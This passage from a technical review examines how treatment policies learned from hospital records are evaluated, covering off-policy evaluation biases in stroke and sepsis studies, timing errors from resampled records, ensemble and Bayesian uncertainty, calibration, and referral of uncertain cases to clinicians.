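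The E-value was also less impressive than it looked. Calculating one requires a risk ratio, which Rhee obtained by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. This formula gives a large ratio even for a tiny effect if the effect is measured precisely. It converts a gain of 0.06 of a Rankin point into a risk ratio of about 9.4. Under a different assumption about how many training runs were independent, the same gain has an E-value of 302. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives too high a value.

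### Values that the policy's own training produced

Some developers skip off-policy evaluation and report the values the system learned during training. Rhee found that these direct estimates were 5 to 131 times larger than FQE's across about 450 training runs.

The likely cause is the maximum in the training rule, which favours treatments whose values are too high by chance. Judging the policy by the same values makes it look better than it is. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) learns new values for a policy that is already fixed, so it doesn't select treatments based on its own overestimates. Rhee cites earlier work in which FQE's ranking of policies had a correlation of 0.89 with their true ranking, compared with less than 0.3 for direct estimates.

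The figure of 131 needs some care because FQE is itself an estimate, and when the FQE gain is close to zero, even a modest direct estimate will be many times larger. Rhee also speculates that published gains of 0.10 to 0.32 might shrink to a few thousandths under FQE, but the study's own checklist lists the three papers it criticises, including the one on the AI Clinician, as using importance sampling or matched patients.

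### How far the stroke study goes

The study covers one registry of specialist hospitals where doctors already followed guidelines closely, which left little for a policy to improve. About 98% of the inputs did not change between the two decisions, so the study provides little evidence about treatments that doctors adjust hour by hour. Its only author works for JLK, a medical AI company, and outside researchers need permission to use the patient data.

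The adjustment may also remove some real benefit, because the prediction model learned from patients who had been treated. Rhee estimates that it could remove up to 27% of a true effect. Correcting for that would raise the gain of 0.0033 to about 0.0045, still under 3% of a Rankin point. The results also do not prove that the policy had no advantage, because the interval around the final estimate of 0.0025 includes the original 0.0069. The study establishes more firmly that the evidence for a gain depended on a choice about the reward that many researchers never examine.

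### Errors in the order of events

Off-policy evaluation also assumes that the records show what doctors knew when they acted. Most studies first group events into fixed windows, such as the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. *The impact of temporal resampling* found some form of resampling in 43 of the 50 studies it reviewed.

Suppose software groups a patient's records from noon to 4 pm into one window. The patient's glucose reaches 250 mg/dL at 1 pm, and a nurse increases the insulin at 1:10. If the software pairs that treatment with all the measurements in the window, it treats a 3 pm reading as something the nurse already knew when increasing the insulin. Tang and colleagues studied this kind of misalignment in sepsis data in *Off by a beat*. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary, the misalignment led to inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of patient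 states and affects more than 80% of the literature.

The proposed remedy, which Sun and Tang use, is to pair each window's measurements with the treatment in the next window. This stops later readings from leaking into earlier decisions, but it also pairs the insulin given at 1:10 with readings from before noon. The high glucose at 1 pm then appears to follow the dose, so a system could learn that insulin raises glucose.

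*The impact of temporal resampling* found that, in real intensive-care records, when a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same window, their order was reversed in this way more than 70% of the time. Wider windows made the problem worse. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose.

The researchers then tested the effect of resampling in a simulated trial with virtual diabetes patients, training the same algorithms on original and resampled records. Policies trained on four-hour windows performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timings, and all of them did worse than the simulated clinician that generated the data. FQE failed to detect this because, on the windowed records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. It was fairly accurate on the original records.

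Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) overestimated how well the policies would perform because it was trained on the same distorted records as they were. The simulation may exaggerate the problem because it randomised the time between decisions, whereas real doctors check unstable patients more often.

Shorter time steps preserve more of the order of events but make importance sampling harder. An 80-hour stay has 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps. If doctors agreed with a policy 80% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, about 1.2% of patient records would match the policy for all 20 steps, but only about one in 57 million would for all 80. Real decisions are less independent, because a dose often stays the same for hours.

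Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on sepsis data. The one-hour and two-hour policies did best overall when training used a fixed estimate of doctors' behaviour, but the pattern changed with a different training set-up. Sun and Tang scored the policies by importance sampling on old records, so the scores can't show which window would be safest for patients. They capped the largest weights, and the cap rose from about 1,400 for 20 steps to about 4 trillion for 80.

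### Which checks help

The effective sample size (ESS) is a useful first check. In the stroke study it was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, even though there were only two decisions. Rhee therefore rejected importance sampling and relied mainly on fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

Covariate balance tests whether the weights correctly account for why doctors chose each treatment. If they do, patients given different treatments should look alike after weighting in age, blood pressure and other recorded features. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire) applied this test to sepsis data prepared in the same way as in earlier RL studies.

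In patients held out of training, weighting improved the balance for only the first two four-hour steps. After that, it made the groups less alike than they were without weights. When the researchers considered fluids alone, which reduced the options from 25 to 5, the improvement lasted for four steps.

Spear and colleagues showed that two standard ways of controlling extreme weights, capping them and dividing them by their total, only appeared to solve the problem. Over a long stay, nearly every patient's weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally, as if unweighted. The test is therefore most informative early in a stay and before any capping. Even passing it would not prove that the records contain every reason for a treatment.

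Comparing estimators can also expose errors. Under the standard stroke reward, a doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from FQE by 0.055, eight times the gain estimated by FQE. After Rhee removed prognosis from the outcome, the difference fell to 0.007. This was within the study's 0.02 threshold for acceptable agreement, but still twice the remaining gain of 0.0033. Agreement supports a claimed benefit only if the estimators differ by much less than that benefit.

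Two estimators can also agree because they have the same error. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* guards against one source of shared error by training its FQE models separately from the model that selects treatments, but both of its estimators still depend on the same hospital records.

Another check is to alter a patient's data and see whether the recommendation changes sensibly. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) compared a system that imitates doctors with one that uses conservative Q-learning and isn't given previous doses. The imitator scored slightly higher on fitted Q evaluation (FQE), 65.3 to 63.4.

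The researchers then raised the lactate values in the test records and left everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for more support as lactate rises, and the second system increased treatment by about 10%. The imitator reduced it by about 15%, then partly reversed the reduction at extreme values. Ren and Liao think the imitator had learned from dying patients, whose lactate was high and whose doctors had stopped treatment to keep them comfortable. The records did not identify these patients.

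This test revealed a dangerous pattern that the value estimate had not, and a clinician can understand the result without knowing any RL. However, changing lactate alone can produce a set of values that no real patient could have, and the reported trend came from one training run of each system. The measure also combined fluids and vasopressors, so it doesn't show which of them the imitator cut.

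### What no penalty can repair

A penalty can change which treatment a policy prefers, but it can't supply information missing from the records. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), doctors treating sepsis probably used information that the database doesn't contain. If a doctor withheld fluid because of how a patient looked and didn't record that reason, neither a larger penalty nor a second estimator can recover it.

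Grouping patients can destroy recorded information. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that, for a single decision, the value of a policy cannot in general be determined from a data set that merges patients whose evaluation weights differ.

Suppose a data set merges two equally large groups of patients. Doctors gave a drug to 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and 90% of the recipients survived. A new policy would give the drug to everyone. If the deaths were all in the group that rarely received it, the policy's survival rate would be 50%. If they were all in the group that usually received it, the rate would be about 94%. The merged records fit both cases, so more of them would not narrow the range. A penalty for rare treatments would not help either, because half the patients in the merged data received the drug, so it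 looks well supported.

Accurate new information could narrow it. Some researchers ask clinicians to judge what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment, and add those answers to the data. In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that such judgements are often imperfect and can make the estimate worse.

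## Bayesian and ensemble estimates of uncertainty

Several accounts of how a treatment works can fit the same hospital records, but an ordinary model learns only one. Bayesian models and ensembles keep several and measure how much their predictions differ. This difference gives an uncertainty estimate for each patient, which a system can display beside its recommendation or subtract from a treatment's estimated value.

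### Averaging over plausible models

A neural network's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training settles on one set of them. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, p(θ), which states how plausible each set is before any data arrive, and updates it with the training data D:

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The result is the posterior, which gives the most weight to parameters that fit both the data and the prior. For a patient with features x, the model averages the predictions from every possible set, weighted by the posterior:

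p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. Suppose only two sets of parameters are plausible. One has a posterior probability of 0.7 and predicts a 20% risk of death for a patient, and the other has a posterior probability of 0.3 and predicts a 60% risk. The posterior predictive risk is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%. A doctor who sees only the 32% can't tell that the two predictions were far apart.

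Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reviews 53 studies, mostly of heart, brain and muscle recordings, and compares the methods in use.

### Four practical methods

A Gaussian process puts the prior on the predictions instead of on a network's parameters. It assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, and the developer chooses how to measure similarity. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the records contain one past patient, whose outcome has measurement noise with variance 0.1. If the correlation between that patient and a new one is 0.9, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.9²/1.1 = 0.26. If the correlation is 0.1, the remaining variance is 0.99, so the past patient's record barely reduces the uncertainty.

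That calculation does not use the past patient's outcome, so once the developer has fixed the similarity measure and the noise, a surprising outcome changes the prediction but not the stated uncertainty. The method suits small data sets because doubling the number of records makes the exact calculation take about eight times as long.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(θ), often a separate bell curve for each parameter. Training adjusts the curves to maximise

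average of log p(D|θ) under q − KL(q(θ)‖p(θ)).

The first term rewards a good fit to the data. The second keeps q close to the prior, using the same kind of divergence that keeps some policies close to doctors' choices. Separate bell curves can't represent parameters that are plausible only in combination, such as two that must rise and fall together. Training takes more computation than for an ordinary network and can become unstable when the network has many layers.

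Dropout is a common training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. Normally all the units are on when the network makes a prediction. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random and repeats the prediction many times, so each run uses a slightly different network. A network that already uses dropout needs no further training. However, de Jong and colleagues estimate that each prediction takes roughly 50 to 100 times as much computing, which could be too slow for continuous heart or brain monitoring. The developer also chooses how many units to switch off, and that choice affects how much the predictions vary.

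A deep ensemble consists of several networks, typically five to ten, that start from different random parameters and train on the same data. Developers treat the networks as a small sample from the posterior. Training an ensemble takes five to ten times as much computation as training one network, but prediction takes less than with dropout. De Jong and colleagues consider deep ensembles the best current method for estimating epistemic uncertainty. For simpler models such as logistic regression, training gives the same result from any starting point, so developers train each member of the ensemble on a different resample of the patients, as Kompa and colleagues did with the heart-disease data.

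These methods aren't always worth the extra computation. De Jong and colleagues found few studies that compared them with a single ordinary network, whose probabilities are often good estimates of uncertainty. They recommend that every study make that comparison. Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* that clinical use of such estimates is still uncommon, so the question has rarely come up in hospitals.

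### Splitting the total

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For an event with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit at 50%, about 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and zero when the outcome is certain. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information.

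The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after learning which model is right. The mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty, because it measures how much learning which model is right would reveal about the outcome. It is zero when all the models agree.

Two groups of three models can have the same average prediction and still differ completely on this measure:

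| | Predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% | Predictions of 50%, 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy | (0.47 + 1 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.65 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 0.35 bits | 0 bits |

When there are several possible diagnoses, a single figure for the models' total disagreement doesn't show which ones they disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) therefore splits the mutual information by diagnosis. Each diagnosis contributes roughly the variance of the models' probabilities for it divided by twice their average, so the same variance counts 50 times as much for a diagnosis with an average probability of 1% as for one at 50%. A system could then refer a patient when the models disagree about a torn aorta, but not when they only disagree about which of two harmless conditions is causing the chest pain.

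### Uncertainty about a treatment's value

In a treatment policy, the uncertain quantity is the total reward that follows a treatment. Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, applied the split to a version of the AI Clinician, a year before the study of its four safety rules. Their system estimates a range of possible returns for each treatment, divided into quantiles, and does so under different plausible parameters. It then calculates

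epistemic uncertainty = average, over quantiles, of the variance between parameter sets

aleatoric uncertainty = variance, over quantiles, of the average across parameter sets.

Suppose one set of parameters predicts returns of −50 and +50 at two quantiles, and another predicts −30 and +70. The two sets differ by 20 points at each quantile, so the epistemic variance is 100. Averaged across the two sets, the quantiles are −40 and +60, so the aleatoric variance is 2,500. Most of the uncertainty would come from differences in how patients respond.

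The team first tested the estimates in two simple grid worlds. In one, they removed nearly all the training examples of moves that started in the central square, and the epistemic estimate for that square rose. In the other, wind pushed the system off a cliff 20% of the time, and the aleatoric estimate was highest where the wind had the most chances to push it off. On the sepsis records, with 752 states and 25 actions, states with more visits had lower epistemic uncertainty.

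These results suggest that the epistemic estimate follows the amount of data, at least for patient states. Counting visits to a state doesn't show how often patients in that state received a particular dose, so the AI could still recommend a treatment that a common kind of patient rarely received. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors could concentrate on the most uncertain patients and leave the others "under the care" of the AI. That would be safe only if low uncertainty meant low risk, but they did not compare either estimate with deaths or treatment errors.

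Liu and colleagues used uncertainty to offer doctors a range of doses. They trained their sepsis system on 21,189 intensive-care stays, with 200 patient states and 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The system had only 6,000 values to learn, so they could repeat the training on 100 resampled sets of patients. For each patient, the display marks doses green if their estimated value is not significantly below the best, red if it is significantly below, and blue if doctors never gave them in that state.

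The system rejected 69.9% of the doses doctors had given, with a stated confidence of 99%. That confidence comes from a significance test comparing the 100 resampled values for one dose with the 100 for another, so it is not a 99% chance that each rejected dose was wrong. More resampling can make a small gap look more certain without adding any patients. With 100 resamples, a gap smaller than one standard deviation can be enough to reject a dose. The blue flag is easier to interpret because it means only that the records contain no such case.

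A policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluid scored about as well as the doctors, which is hard to believe for patients in septic shock and is further evidence that the values were unreliable. The result fits the bias against aggressive treatment that Liu and colleagues found in such policies. They acknowledge that resampling can't detect a bias in the data set itself.

The study compared the estimated values with deaths and found that patients whose treatment had a higher value died less often. But a very sick patient has a low value whatever the dose, so this mainly shows that the system can recognise severe illness. The study did not test whether patients did worse when the estimates were less certain.

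Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, tried to estimate information missing from patients' records. Doctors choose between fluids and vasopressors partly by judging how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist the flow, but the records seldom contain either measurement. The researchers used a simple model in which average blood pressure is proportional to heart rate × blood pumped per beat × resistance. A neural network estimates the hidden quantities from the patient's readings and past treatment. Different combinations can produce the same pressure, so the equations limit the possible values but don't fully determine them.

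The system uses distributional RL, which estimates the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. It chooses among nine treatments every hour, with 15 points for survival and −15 for death, plus small adjustments for organ failure. To measure epistemic uncertainty, the team trained 25 networks on resampled data and calculated how far each network's distribution was from the ensemble's. They then ranked treatments by

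score = β × softmax(Q) + (1 − β) × G − λ × u.

Softmax turns the estimated values into shares that add up to 1, G is the estimated probability that doctors would choose the treatment, and u is the uncertainty. The user sets β, which balances the system's estimates against doctors' habits, and λ, which sets the penalty for uncertainty. Suppose β is 0.5, treatment A has a value share of 0.6, a G of 0.2 and a u of 0.3, and treatment B has a value share of 0.4, a G of 0.3 and a u of 0.1. A scores higher when λ is zero (0.40 against 0.35), but B scores higher once λ exceeds 0.25. Changing λ from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore changes which treatment scores higher, and a doctor has no clinical basis for choosing between those two settings.

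Epistemic uncertainty was higher on average in patients who died and rose as death approached, while in survivors it fell towards discharge. This is the closest any of the three studies came to comparing uncertainty with harm, but it shows only that the system was less certain about dying patients, who are rarer in the records and deteriorate in many different ways. Whether the uncertain recommendations were more dangerous than the confident ones remains untested. A standard organ-failure score would also tend to rise before death.

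The entropy of the predicted returns, a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty, fell sharply as patients neared death because the outcome was becoming predictable. A doctor who took low entropy to mean low danger would have been reassured when the patient was close to death. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not claim that their policy would improve patients' outcomes.

### How models agree and are still wrong

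Models that learn from the same data can repeat its omissions. The system studied by Nanayakkara and colleagues consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors gave them to such patients only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last 10 hours. The pattern remained when the researchers counted a recommendation only if a set share of the networks agreed on it. They point out that families often decide to stop intensive treatment, and that the records did not include those decisions. Because the networks all learned from these records, agreement between them could not have revealed the omission.

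Resampling can also make a lucky result look certain. If five patients received a dose and all five survived, any resample that includes some of them will show 100% survival at that dose. The estimates will hardly vary, even though five survivals in a row could easily be luck. Liu and colleagues note that similar outcomes lead to low estimated uncertainty.

Incorrect outcome labels bias every model trained on them in the same way. If half of a group of patients have sepsis but the hospital's diagnosis codes miss a fifth of the cases, models trained on the codes will all estimate a risk of about 40%. Nanayakkara and colleagues excluded patients who left intensive care alive but died later in hospital, because counting them as survivors would have introduced this kind of error.

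Unmeasured confounders are harder to deal with, because the records may look complete. Suppose half of a hospital's patients receive a drug and 60% of them survive, compared with 80% of the others. Two explanations fit these figures:

| | No hidden difference between patients | Doctors gave the drug only to frailer patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival if everyone gets the drug | 60% | 75% (60% of frail patients, 90% of the rest) |
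| Survival if nobody gets it | 80% | 60% (40% of frail patients, 80% of the rest) |

The drug is harmful in the first case and beneficial in the second. If frailty is not in the records, the predictions of an ensemble's members will converge on the 60% and 80% figures as data accumulate.

In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) call this third source of doubt delphic uncertainty. They prove that the variance of a treatment's estimated value is the sum of aleatoric, epistemic and delphic parts. The delphic part is the variance in expected value across different explanations that fit the same records, and it remains even with unlimited data and no randomness.

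To estimate the uncertainty from hidden confounding, Pace and colleagues train several models that each assume a hidden factor behind both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. They then subtract a multiple of the variance between the models from the target in conservative Q-learning. They report that this improved policies on a sepsis simulator and on real hospital records. Their models cover only some of the possible hidden factors, though, so a small variance doesn't rule out confounding.

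A poor approximation to the posterior can also remove disagreement that should be there. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves this for networks trained across many simulated versions of a problem. Suppose a rare kind of patient responds to a drug either 10% or 90% of the time, with both possibilities equally likely, and none of these patients is in the records. A correct posterior would keep both possibilities, giving a mutual information of 0.53 bits. But the best single prediction is 50%, so well-trained networks all converge on it.

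In the paper's experiment, the measured disagreement between eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits later, while the true value stayed at 0.53 bits. If three networks all predict 50%, the outcome may therefore be random, or the networks may all be giving 50% because they haven't learned to predict it.

Hospitals are more likely to use an ensemble trained on a single data set. For linear models with more parameters than records, the paper proves that the variance between the models in such an ensemble depends on the size of their random starting parameters. Doubling that size quadruples the variance, even if the data stay the same. The variance is a correct estimate of uncertainty only if the starting parameters match a suitable prior.

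### Disputes over the split

Part of the criticism concerns the formula. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that mutual information lacks several desirable properties for a measure of ignorance. For example, predictions spread evenly from 0% to 100% represent complete ignorance, but their mutual information is 0.28 bits, less than the 0.35 bits for predictions of 10%, 50% and 90%.

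Mutual information also changes when all the predictions move by the same amount. Predictions of 40%, 50% and 60% have a mutual information of 0.02 bits, while predictions of 1%, 11% and 21% have 0.06 bits. This may be acceptable in medicine, where the difference between a 1% and a 21% risk of death can matter more than the difference between 40% and 60%.

The paper recommends splitting the variance of the predictions instead, which gives both of these groups the same epistemic score. This doesn't solve the first problem, at least if complete ignorance means an even spread, because the evenly spread predictions still score lower (0.083 against 0.107). *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists several measures proposed for epistemic uncertainty, including one that reverses the comparison inside mutual information. For the predictions of 10%, 50% and 90%, the reversed version gives 0.49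 bits instead of 0.35. A figure for epistemic uncertainty therefore means little unless the developer states which measure produced it.

A more practical objection is that the two estimates interfere with each other. Total uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 1 bit, so if the average entropy (the aleatoric estimate) is 0.9 bits, the mutual information (the epistemic estimate) can't exceed 0.1 bits, even if the models had little relevant training data. De Jong and colleagues cite experiments in which the two estimates rose and fell together across many methods and data sets. This undermines a proposal from sleep medicine to have a clinician review cases with high epistemic uncertainty and to repeat the recording when aleatoric uncertainty is high. De Jong and colleagues consider the proposal infeasible with current methods.

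Larger models may make the problem worse. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes earlier work in which estimated epistemic uncertainty shrank as models grew, even when they had little training data. A hospital that switched to an ensemble of larger models could see its estimated uncertainty fall without any new information about its patients.

Defenders of the split mostly argue that it is useful, though imperfect. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) accepts that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated, but keeps mutual information because it has worked well for choosing new training data and detecting errors. De Jong and colleagues also recommend mutual information for classification, as a best estimate. For doctors, they prefer the average probability and its variance, which are easier to understand.

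Another reply is that nobody takes the textbook definition literally, and that "reducible" means only that some kind of data could reduce the uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* answers that software often does apply the definition literally, for example by collecting more data from the same source when epistemic uncertainty is high. The paper proposes separating epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source, such as a trial, would reduce. An ensemble's disagreement doesn't show which kind of data is needed.

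## Calibration and referring uncertain cases to clinicians

An ensemble's average prediction is a probability, as is the output of most single networks. A hospital can compare these probabilities with patient outcomes and use them to decide which cases to refer to a clinician. Probabilities that closely match outcomes can still lead the hospital to refer the wrong cases.

### Measuring calibration

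Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, put the definition of calibration into a formula. For a model f that predicts a yes-or-no outcome Y from a patient's data X, every stated risk s must satisfy

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s.

Few patients get exactly the same stated risk, so developers sort them into bins of similar risk and compare the average stated risk in each bin with the observed frequency. Here is a made-up reliability table for 1,000 patients:

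| Stated risk | Patients | Had the condition | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0 points |
| 20% | 250 | 75 | 30% | 10 points |
| 60% | 150 | 75 | 50% | 10 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

ECE = Σ (patients in bin / all patients) × |observed frequency − stated risk|

In the table, it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 = 4 percentage points.

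The Brier score is the average of (stated risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, so it needs no bins. Lower scores are better, and confident errors raise the score most. A stated risk of 95% for a healthy patient adds 0.90 to the sum, while 60% adds 0.36. The model in the table scores 0.1225.

A model that gave all 1,000 patients the average risk of 18% would have an ECE of zero, better than the model in the table, although it couldn't distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The Brier score, where lower is better, favors the model in the table, at 0.1225 against 0.148 for the constant model. But the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate patients, and closing both 10-point gaps in the table would only lower it to 0.1185.

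ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of rain forecasts from 1920 in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them. With 15 forecasts, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the gap between the forecasts and the observed rate could easily be chance. Wider bins reduce this noise but can hide real errors.

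A model's calibration error may also be low only because the condition is rare, as *TCE* (2023) describes. A model that gives every patient a risk of 0% misses every case, but its ECE falls from 50 points when half the patients have the condition to 2 points when 2% do.

### Temperature scaling

Many networks are overconfident, meaning their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number T, which the developer fits on patients held out of training. For a yes-or-no outcome, it divides the log-odds by T:

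log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) / T

When T is 2, a risk of 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%. A risk of 50% stays at 50%, so the method can't correct a model that overestimates every risk.

Corrections of this kind never change the order of the patients. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that they do little to help a model choose which patients to refer to clinicians. Methods that draw on more information, such as ensembles, can change the order.

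Calibration is still worth having, because it lets a hospital derive a treatment threshold from the costs of each error. Silva Filho and colleagues give the rule:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If missing a bleed is nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, doctors should scan anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the model predicts a 10% risk for patients whose actual risk is 25%, doctors who rely on it will skip scans that patients needed.

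### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, the model withholds its answer when its confidence score falls below a cut-off, and a clinician handles the case. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage, and plotting accuracy against coverage gives an accuracy–coverage curve.

If a model is right 80% of the time, referring cases at random leaves its accuracy on the remaining cases at 80%, whatever the coverage (the share of cases not referred). With a perfect confidence score, all the errors would be referred first, so accuracy would be 89% at 90% coverage (0.8/0.9) and 100% at 80% coverage or less. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this ideal accuracy and the actual accuracy the selective classification gap. They attribute it to randomness in the outcomes, limits of the model, errors in ranking, small test sets, and practical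 problems such as distribution shift.

Chance plays a large part in medical outcomes. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) uses lung-cancer risk as an example of a task where accurate predictions may be impossible. If a patient's risk is 50%, referring the case raises the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, but the clinician can't predict the outcome any better and may have lost a correct estimate of the risk.

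The usual confidence score is also poorly suited to medical decisions. Most systems refer cases with high entropy, which peaks at a risk of 50%. But if patients get a scan when their risk is above 10%, the hardest decisions are about those near that threshold, at 9% or 11%. A patient at 50% is well above it and should get the scan, even though the outcome is very uncertain.

### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

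*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested referral by entropy on intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR, which hold records and chest X-rays from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. Each of the 7,841 training examples paired a patient's records over time with a chest X-ray. The models estimated the probability of 25 conditions, which ranged in prevalence from 6% (upper respiratory disease) to 45% (fluid and electrolyte disorders).

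The researchers compared a model that used only the records, one that used only the X-ray, and three that combined them, training each five times. Their main combined model, MedFuse, ranked patients best, with an average AUROC of 0.739. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher predicted risk than one without it.

| Model | AUROC | AUROC with referral | ECE | Error among patients with the condition | Error among patients without it |
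|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4% | 60.4% | 14.3% |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4% | 54.7% | 5.7% |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1% | 49.2% | 8.9% |

The referral column summarises AUROC across all the cut-offs for patients who were not referred. If referral removed the cases the model was getting wrong, this figure should be higher than the ordinary AUROC, but it was lower for all three models and for the other two combined models. For stroke and related conditions, MedFuse's ordinary AUROC was 0.856, while its AUROC with referral was 0.560, close to chance.

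Lechuga López and colleagues blame poor calibration, arguing that the low overall calibration error hides severe overconfidence about patients who have the condition, so the model keeps cases it should refer. Across conditions, a larger calibration error among those patients was associated with worse results after referral. Temperature scaling lowered MedFuse's ECE slightly, to 1.97%, but left its AUROC with referral at 0.705, as expected, because it doesn't change how predictions are ranked.

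### What the 49% measures

The 49% error does not show that MedFuse is badly calibrated. Assessing calibration requires grouping patients by their predicted risk, but this measure groups them by their true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction.

If a condition has 5% prevalence and a model gives everyone a risk of 5%, the model is calibrated. Its more likely answer for each patient is "no", with 95% confidence. That answer is wrong for every patient who has the condition, so the measure gives an error of 95% among them. Only a model that recognised nearly every sick patient with near certainty would score close to zero.

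The published figures follow this pattern. Gastrointestinal bleeding had a prevalence of 7.1%, so a calibrated model that gave everyone the average risk would have an error of 92.9% among patients with a bleed, compared with 89.6% for MedFuse. For upper respiratory disease, the corresponding figures are 93.7% and 92.1%. Stroke is nearly as rare, but MedFuse was much better at recognising it, and the error was 50.6%. The measure therefore reflects how rare a condition is and how well the model separates patients who have it from those who don't, and a perfectly calibrated model could have any of these error values.

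"Overconfidence" is also misleading. An error of 89.6% means the model's average predicted risk for patients with a bleed was about 10%. The model failed to identify these patients, which is a serious weakness, but it did not overstate their risk.

The paper defines class-wise error inconsistently. Its formula groups cases by predicted class, while the estimate it reports groups them by actual class. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) gives the standard version, which compares the stated probability of a class with how often that class occurs among cases given that probability.

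### Why referral lowered the ranking score

Entropy rises with risk up to 50%. If nearly all the stated risks for a condition are below one half, the patients with the highest entropy are the ones most likely to be sick, and referral removes them first. A hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model shows the effect:

| Stated risk | Patients | Have the condition | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 0.14 bits |
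| 10% | 200 | 20 | 0.47 bits |
| 36% | 100 | 36 | 0.94 bits |

If the hospital refers the 100 patients with the highest entropy, a clinician reviews a tenth of the cases and sees 36 of the 70 sick patients. AUROC falls from 0.81 for all patients to 0.69 for the remaining 900, because the referral removes the sick patients who were easiest to pick out. But if the model answers "no" for everyone whose predicted risk is below 50%, its accuracy rises from 93.0% for all patients to 96.2% for the remaining 900.

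AUROC can therefore fall even when referral is useful. In the study, AUROC with referral was higher than ordinary AUROC for all nine conditions with a prevalence above 23%. It was lower for 15 of the 16 rarer conditions and only 0.002 higher for the other, conduction disorders. This pattern is expected under the entropy explanation, since stated risks for common conditions fall on both sides of 50%. Lechuga López and colleagues note that the scores collapse at extreme cut-offs, when very few sick patients are left.

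### Reweighting the rare cases

The researchers also retrained the models so that errors on patients with a rare condition counted for more. They describe the benefit as modest and inconsistent. For MedFuse, the averages were:

| Measure | Standard | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.739 | 0.742 |
| AUROC with referral | 0.705 | 0.764 |
| Error among patients with the condition | 49.2% | 8.4% |
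| ECE, fixed bins | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| ECE, bins of equal size | 2.9% | 20.3% |
| Brier score | 0.135 | 0.197 |

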